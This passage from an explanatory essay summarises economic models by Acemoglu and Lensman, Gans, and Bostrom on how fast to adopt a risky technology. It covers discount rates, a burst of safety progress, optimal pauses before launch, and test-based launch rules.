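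Acemoglu and Lensman found that a technology with faster growth should often spread more slowly. With a discount rate of 4%, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth makes the permanent damage larger. Future output also loses little present value through delay, because growth nearly cancels the discounting. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, adoption falls to zero.

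They don't examine what a different discount rate would do, but their formula shows that a higher one speeds up adoption. At 5% instead of 4%, full adoption takes about 36 years for the slower technology and 32 for the faster one, so the faster one is no longer the last to spread. The reason is that the gain in output comes now, while most of the damage comes in the future and never ends. In Bostrom's model a failure does its harm at once by ending everyone's present life, and this is why discounting can favour caution there. (Their 4% is also an interest rate on output, so it isn't comparable with his 3%.)

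The result about growth holds only when the damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up adoption, though some delay is still best. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast however many sectors have adopted. Gans changes this assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If regulators learn about harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals the harms sooner and lets people respond.

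The right assumption depends on the harm. People can learn from a faulty medical program or a wave of online fraud and then correct the problem, but not from a failure that kills everyone. Gans's argument therefore doesn't apply to launching the full version of a technology that could fail that way. It could still apply to weaker versions, provided their failures resemble those of the full version.

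### A burst of safety progress

Some learning may be possible only once the technology exists. Bostrom expects safety research to be moderately productive before then, because researchers can work only on earlier systems and theory. Once they have the real system, they can also use its abilities to speed up their work, until they run out of easy problems. This is why the rate of progress changes in his more detailed model.

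These rates explain why a short pause is often best. The table applies the earlier formulas to each stage, with Q = 2 and a 3% discount rate. The last column gives the quality ratio above which discounting favours acting sooner.

| Time since the technology became available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk threshold | Critical Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four months | 70% | 3% | 1.02 |
| Next year | 25% | 12% | 1.08 |
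| Next five years | 5% | 37% | 1.5 |
| After that | 2% | 53% | 2.2 |

Suppose the risk is 50% when the technology becomes available. By the end of the second stage, after about 1.3 years, it has fallen to 26%. While progress is fast, people should wait until the risk falls to 12%, so they should still be waiting. Then progress slows, the threshold rises to 37%, and they should launch at once. The risk is still 26%, but another year of waiting would now reduce it by much less.

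Bostrom gets the same 1.3 years, although he also gives extra QALYs diminishing weight, which lowers the thresholds somewhat. At the usual death rate, none of his 56 combinations requires a pause of more than 6.3 years. With a Q of 2, discounting is a reason for haste in the first three stages but a reason to wait in the last.

If people can also choose how soon the technology becomes available, many of the best plans involve getting it sooner. Suppose it is due in five years, the initial risk is 50%, and safety improves by only 5% a year until then. The best plan is to get the technology immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. When the initial risk is 95%, it is better to use the full five years and then pause for another five. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the technology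 quickly and then take their time before launching it.

This advice relies on a burst of progress that he assumes but doesn't measure. If the burst didn't come, people who had hurried towards it would have given up years of ordinary safety research. The advice also requires people to be able to pause once they have the technology, and competition might not let them.

### A rule in place of a date

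In all these versions, people know how large the risk is. Bostrom drops this assumption in his last model, where the risk when the technology becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

Such a test is crude, but it changes people's estimates considerably. By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50% to 40%. It drops to 24% if the system passes and rises to 64% if it fails. The test can't separate moderately safe systems from each other, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten.

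The best plan is now a rule about which results justify a launch. Bostrom compared it with the best fixed pause for people who have no tests:

| When the technology becomes available, and progress in the slower stage | Average pause, no tests | Average pause, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now, 5% a year | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
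| Now, 10% a year | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |
| In 10 years, 5% a year | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| In 20 years, 10% a year | 3.6 months | 3.0 months | 4.2% | 4.2% |

Tests sometimes lengthen the average pause and sometimes shorten it. In the second row, people accept a slightly higher average risk because they save two years of waiting. They are better off with tests in every row, though by less than 4% of expected utility in the first and by almost nothing in the last. Tests might be worth more in reality, since they could also show researchers what to work on next.

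The averages don't show the rule's main effect, which is to make the wait depend on how dangerous the system is. In the first row, people without tests wait 3.9 years whether the system is nearly harmless or nearly certain to kill them. With tests, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

Tests also become rare as safety work slows down. The first comes after about two months, but once the risk is falling by only 2% a year, removing another fifth of it takes 11 years. Waiting for one more result at that stage would take up a large part of a person's remaining life.

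A rule like this makes it easier to tell learning from procrastination. People who postpone a launch after a failed test are still following their original plan. If they postpone after a result they had agreed would be good enough, they have changed their minds without a new reason. Someone with present bias and a Q of 2 would be more likely to break the rule by launching before the system had passed. Bostrom warns that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.
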